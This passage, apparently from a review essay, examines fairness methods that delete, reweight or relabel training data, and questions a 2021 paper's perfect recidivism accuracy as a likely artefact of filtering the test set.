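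In some runs on the Salary dataset, the filter apparently removed about a third of the test set. The dataset has 52 people, so the test set should have ten or eleven. But the reported accuracies include 57% for learning fair representations and 71% for adversarial debiasing, which match four and five correct answers out of seven. No number of correct answers out of ten or eleven gives either percentage. The experiment provides little evidence about accuracy in any case, because the untreated models, column removal and the method all score 100% on it.

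### Perfect scores on the recidivism data

The method's most accurate model predicts actual reoffending with 100% accuracy, both at λ = 0 and at λ > 0. No other study cited here comes close to this on unfiltered COMPAS data. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that people with no expertise predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS did, and that a defendant's age and number of prior convictions were enough to match it.

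Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, report that the average participant in that study was 62% accurate and COMPAS was 65% accurate. When they repeated the experiment, participants who were told after each answer whether it was right reached 64%, and a logistic regression model reached 68%. Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, gave short descriptions of 1,000 defendants to three language models, including GPT-4o, and the best of them was almost as accurate as COMPAS.

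These results suggest that accuracy is limited mostly by the data. A few facts about a person's age, charge and record leave much unknown about what they will do over the next two years. Mallari and colleagues also mention objections to using COMPAS as a benchmark, based on doubts about how its reoffending label is measured. Those doubts are a reason to distrust both the 68% and the 100%, but they do not explain the difference between them.

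The filter could explain the 100% accuracy. For a model to score 100%, the filter has to remove every case that the model gets wrong. If the model would be right about 68% of the full test data, the filter must remove at least the other 32%, or about 390 of 1,230 people. It seems less likely that Verma and colleagues had more informative features than other researchers, because their untreated models reach only 77% even on the filtered data. The people left after filtering may have outcomes that follow a simple rule, or they may nearly all have the same outcome. The number of people left and their outcomes would show which is true.

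Removing discrimination is a much less likely explanation for the higher accuracy, because the untreated model discriminated very little. At λ = 0, the most accurate untreated model treated only 0.094% of similar pairs differently. The method reduced this to 0.0016%, while accuracy rose by 23 percentage points. The method's least discriminating model had no discriminatory pairs but was only 74% accurate, while the model that reached 100% had about ten among 615,000 pairs.

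On COMPAS's predictions, the method's most accurate models also score 100%, against 74% for the untreated models when λ = 0 and 66% when λ is higher. The published figures for reoffending don't apply here, because the task is to reproduce a program's output. But Dartmouth notes that COMPAS uses over a hundred pieces of information about each person, and the networks had ten. It would be surprising if ten were enough to reproduce its predictions perfectly for an unfiltered group of defendants.

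Verma and colleagues do not report two tests that would help separate the method's effect from the filter's. The simpler one is to score the same models on the full test data as well, which needs no new training. The other is to add known bias to a dataset, as Wick and colleagues did, and check whether the method deletes the points with altered labels and whether the retrained model predicts the original labels better.

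## Other methods that delete or reweight training data

Researchers had deleted individual training points to improve fairness before 2021. In *Fairway*, Chakraborty, Majumder and colleagues (2020) train a separate model on each group's data, such as one on men's and one on women's. They run both models on every training point, delete the points on which the two disagree, and train a single model on the rest. They then tune that model's settings for both accuracy and fairness.

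Suppose a bank lends to men who earn over 30,000 and to women who earn over 50,000. The two models disagree about everyone who earns between 30,000 and 50,000, so Fairway deletes all of these men and women. Income alone predicts every remaining decision, so using sex would not help a new model fit the data. But this data doesn't show where between 30,000 and 50,000 the new threshold should be.

Fairway needs no influence function and only one extra model per group, but it can delete a lot of data. It removed from 1.7% of the Credit default data to 15.6% of the COMPAS records with sex as the sensitive attribute. Chakraborty and colleagues deleted points only from the training data. On the Adult data, the share of high earners the untreated model recognised differed by 30 percentage points between the sexes. After deletion and tuning, the gap was 3 points, but the share recognised across both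 sexes fell from 42% to 24%. Biased test labels cannot explain this loss, because the Adult labels record what people earned. On COMPAS with race as the sensitive attribute, the equivalent gap grew from 9 to 13 points.

### Comparing recorded decisions directly

Agarwal, Chaudhari and Bhowmik (2022), in *Simultaneous Improvement of ML Model Fairness and Performance*, look for conflicting decisions in the data without training a model first. They compare every man who had a favourable outcome with every woman who had an unfavourable one, and flag pairs whose features are almost the same (a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 is the maximum). They rank people by their number of matches and delete the top 1% or 2% of each sex. The table gives their results for two of the four kinds of classifier they tried, including XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

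| Data and classifier | Accuracy: raw data | 1% deleted | 2% deleted | Statistical disparity: raw data | 1% deleted | 2% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, XGBoost | 84% | 85% | 85% | 18% | 9% | 10% |
| Adult, logistic regression | 76% | 76% | 76% | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| German credit, XGBoost | 73% | 74% | 76% | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| German credit, logistic regression | 69% | 69% | 69% | 22% | 4% | 6% |

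These improvements may not be due to deletion. On the Adult data, 1% is only 324 people. Besides deleting points, Agarwal and colleagues drop the sensitive attribute and the features that correlate with it, and reweight the remaining points so that both sexes have the same rate of favourable outcomes. Either step could reduce disparity by itself, and they do not report results for each step separately.

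The gains in accuracy on German credit are also uncertain. They list 1,000 people before deletion, which is the whole dataset, so they may have deleted points before setting aside the test data. If a fifth of the data was used for testing, deleting 2% would remove about four of the 200 test cases. That could raise accuracy by one or two points if the model had been getting those cases wrong.

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *AIM*, also compare people directly, but give each training point a bias score between 0 and 1. The score is the weighted share of similar people in the other group who got the opposite decision. Closer matches get more weight, and so do more credible decisions. A decision is more credible when similar members of the same group got the same decision. This weighting prevents one unusual loan to a man from making the refusals of similar women look biased. They then either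 delete a small share of points with high scores or augment the data using points with low scores.

The seven invented loan decisions from the 2021 paper show how this differs from ranking by influence. If applicants count as similar when their incomes are at most 0.2 apart, the black applicant with an income of 0.9 whom the bank refused scores 1, because both similar white applicants got loans. The black applicant with an income of 1.0 who got a loan scores 0, although this row came second in the influence ranking.

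A reviewer can look up the cases behind each score, which is harder with an influence estimate. But the score does not measure how much a point affects the trained model, so deleting the points with the highest scores may change few predictions. Selection bias can also produce high scores, even without prejudice. In the example of the branch that refinanced failing businesses, the women's refusals would score highly because men with similar files got loans.

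Liu and colleagues check their scores with experiments and case studies on real data. Verma and colleagues do not examine the individual points they deleted from real datasets, so their results do not show how many of those points were biased.

### Using influence on group measures

*Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) uses influence functions, as the 2021 method does, but estimates each training point's effect on a group fairness measure instead of on unfair predictions for similar pairs. It replaces the loss on one case in the influence formula with a smooth version of statistical disparity. A positive value then means that giving a training point more weight would increase disparity, so the method drops the points with the largest positive values. It estimates how far dropping each point would move the model's parameters and shifts the parameters by the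 total, without retraining the model. It measures disparity on separate validation data as it drops more points, and stops when disparity no longer falls.

Dropping the 500 most influential points this way reduced statistical disparity on held-out test data from Adult from 18 percentage points to 1. The method also worked on a toxic-comment classifier built on the language model BERT. In one version, the disparity between comments that mention Muslims and other comments fell from 24.6 to 1.1 points. Balanced accuracy, which gives toxic and harmless comments equal weight, fell from 58.4% to 57.1%.

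The method avoids retraining, so it is practical for models that take a lot of computation to train. But the edited model only approximates one trained on the reduced data, and the approximation gets worse as the method drops more points. Sattigeri and colleagues found that dropping only the most influential points worked better than dropping every point with a positive value. They also chose the points with one set of data and tested the result on another, whereas Verma and colleagues measured discrimination on the same kind of invented pairs that guided their deletions.

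Deletion can also target accuracy directly. D3M, a 2024 method from MIT, removes the training points that contribute most to a model's errors on the group for which it performs worst. According to MIT's *Researchers reduce bias in AI models while preserving or improving accuracy*, D3M maintains overall accuracy and removes far fewer points than balancing group sizes would. Targeting accuracy suits medical diagnosis, where a patient mainly needs a correct answer. It is less suitable when the recorded decisions are unfair, because a fair prediction would then count as an error.

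### Losing relevant data or whole groups

In *Trusting Fair Data*, Duong and Conrad (2024) cite the 2021 paper as an example of methods that remove training points for fairness. They object that such methods can discard relevant data and even eliminate a whole group, and they illustrate this with four rows of data.

| Row | Group | Outcome | First subset | Second subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Favourable | Keep | Keep |
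| 2 | B | Favourable | Keep | Keep |
| 3 | C | Unfavourable | Delete | Delete |
| 4 | C | Favourable | Delete | Keep |

In the full data, everyone in groups A and B has a favourable outcome but only half of group C does, so the largest disparity between two groups is 50 percentage points. Both subsets reduce it to zero, but the first does so by deleting everyone in group C, which hides the discrimination instead of correcting it.

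Duong and Conrad therefore add two criteria. Coverage requires at least one row from every group, which only the second subset satisfies. Data loss is the share of rows deleted, which is 50% for the first subset and 25% for the second. Coverage is a weak requirement, though. The second subset meets it but has no unfavourable outcomes left, so a model trained on it would have no examples of refusals to learn from.

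Their method searches for a subset with low disparity and low data loss. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and randomly alters candidate subsets and keeps the best ones. Any subset that lacks a group gets a disparity of 1.01, which is worse than the highest real value of 1.

The result depends heavily on how the user weighs disparity against data loss. In one version, Duong and Conrad score a subset by dividing its disparity by that of the original data and adding the fraction of rows deleted. Lower scores are better. On Adult, this version kept 54% of the rows and reduced disparity in the training data from 17% to 5%. That subset scores 0.05/0.17 + 0.46, or about 0.75, while the full data scores 1. In another version, they divide disparity by 1.01 instead, which gives it less weight. The same subset would then score 0.51 and the full data 0.17, so deleting that many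 rows is no longer worthwhile. With this version, the search kept 99% of the rows and reduced disparity only to 16%.

The reduction in disparity probably does not require deleting 46% of the data. For example, if two groups of 100 people have acceptance rates of 30% and 13%, deleting 20 accepted people from the first group lowers its rate to 12.5% and removes only 10% of the data. The search may delete more than necessary because it starts from random subsets that keep between about 50% and 99% of the rows.

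Duong and Conrad then trained four kinds of classifier on the original and reduced data, and tested them on unaltered data. They found no clear trend in fairness or predictive performance. In one experiment, the models trained on reduced data were significantly less fair. They conclude that their method guarantees an improvement only in the training data.

For example, suppose a bank lends to everyone who earns over 50,000, and more men than women earn that much. Deleting enough of the accepted men can equalise the acceptance rates in the data. But in the remaining data, everyone who earns over 50,000 still got a loan and no one else did. A model trained on these data learns the same rule as before, so its acceptance rates for new male and female applicants differ as much as they did originally.

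These results do not directly refute the 2021 method. Duong and Conrad choose rows by the disparity in the recorded outcomes, without using a model, whereas Verma and colleagues choose points by their effect on a model's predictions, and retrain and measure the model after every deletion. Verma and colleagues also aim to reduce individual discrimination, which Duong and Conrad do not measure.

The objection about lost data applies to the 2021 method. Algorithm 2 sets no limit on how many points it can delete from a group, and Verma and colleagues do not report how many it deleted from each. If it deleted every black applicant, the new model could not learn any link between race and the bank's decisions. The model's individual discrimination might then be low, and the algorithm would accept the model. A user could guard against this by setting a minimum size for each group.

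### Reducing a point's weight

Deleting a point is the same as giving it a weight of zero in training. Reweighting also allows weights between zero and full weight, so a suspect decision can still contribute some information. In 2022, Li and Liu proposed a reweighting method that estimates each training point's influence on fairness and predictive performance, and sets weights that balance the two.

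*IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) calculates how removing each training point would change the model's loss on each of two groups, and uses the difference between the two changes to identify points that contribute to unfairness. One version gives all of these points the same reduced weight. The other chooses a separate weight for each point, reducing the total weight as little as possible while achieving a required gain in fairness and limiting the loss of performance. Both versions then retrain the model.

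The version with separate weights reduced statistical disparity by an average of 54% with logistic regression on seven datasets. Yang and colleagues also report that three other group measures improved and none became worse. For neural networks, they calculated influence from the last layer only, because the formula requires a convex loss. The table compares neural network results for their method and for the version of Li and Liu's method that targets statistical disparity.

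| | Untreated | Li and Liu's method | IFFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: accuracy | 84.2% | 84.2% | 84.1% |
| Adult: statistical disparity | 19.3% | 16.8% | 17.3% |
| COMPAS: accuracy | 62.0% | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| COMPAS: statistical disparity | 16.0% | 10.3% | 8.4% |

Neither method is clearly better, and neither improves accuracy on these two datasets. On Adult, both leave most of the disparity in place. All the methods that Yang and colleagues tried with neural networks on COMPAS had accuracies between 59% and 62%, far below the 100% that Verma and colleagues report on their debiased test set. This gap is further reason to think that filtering the test data produced much of that score, although the two papers do not use the same rows and features.

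Yang and colleagues do not measure individual discrimination, so their results cannot show whether reweighting would reduce it more than deletion does. The four group measures are still a useful check because, according to *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, different fairness measures should agree on data that represent a fair world. The 2021 method does less well by this standard, because statistical disparity rose in three of its eight experiments while individual discrimination fell to zero.

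Reweighting is less likely than deletion to eliminate a small group from the data, but it requires a training procedure that accepts weights, and the weights can be hard to explain. Sattigeri and colleagues restrict their weights to 0 and 1, partly because optimised weights are typically not interpretable. An auditor can inspect a list of deleted loan decisions more easily than thousands of decisions with weights such as 0.83. *How to be fair?* found that reweighting corrected selection bias but not label bias. Lowering the weight of a prejudiced loan refusal reduces its influence but does not correct its label.

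### Changing labels

Relabelling keeps every row and can correct a prejudiced decision if the new label is right. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest, but did not test, giving each suspect point the most common label among its nearest neighbours when Fairway would delete too much data. If the bank has refused most black applicants in an area, the most common label may be the same prejudiced one.

Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, reverse a few training labels, retrain the network and check whether its prediction for one person changes. On four larger datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, they could change the prediction for 9% to 22% of the people they tested by reversing at most 0.1% of the labels. On three smaller datasets, they tried every suitable label in turn and found that reversing just one could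 change the prediction for 20% to 30% of people.

This lets a rejected applicant find out whether the rejection depended on a few past decisions, which a dataset-wide measure of discrimination does not reveal. It does not show that those decisions were unfair, because reversing a correct label can also change a prediction, and it does not make the model fairer for everyone else.

Kim and colleagues also tried four ways of calculating influence and found them too slow. On the Student data, which Verma and colleagues also used, the calculation took from just under one hour to about 70 hours for each person tested. The formula need not be so slow for small networks, because a computer can invert the Hessian of a 1,000-parameter model in about a second. The software or larger networks may have caused the delay.

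Their faster alternative uses linear regression as a substitute for the network. Its prediction for a person is a weighted sum of the training labels,

prediction = *z*₁*y*₁ + *z*₂*y*₂ + … + *z*ₙ*y*ₙ

where *y*ᵢ is the label of training point *i* and *z*ᵢ depends only on people's features. A large *z*ᵢ, positive or negative, means that reversing the label would change the prediction a lot. Kim and colleagues average this ranking with one based on how similarly the network's neurons respond to the training point and the person tested.

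On German credit, the combined ranking found a suitable label for all 38 people for whom one existed, while random choices found one for 17. Calculating the ranking took less than a tenth of a second per person. This supports ranking points with a simpler substitute model. However, the 2021 method deletes a row's features as well as its label, so the same weights would not predict the effect exactly.
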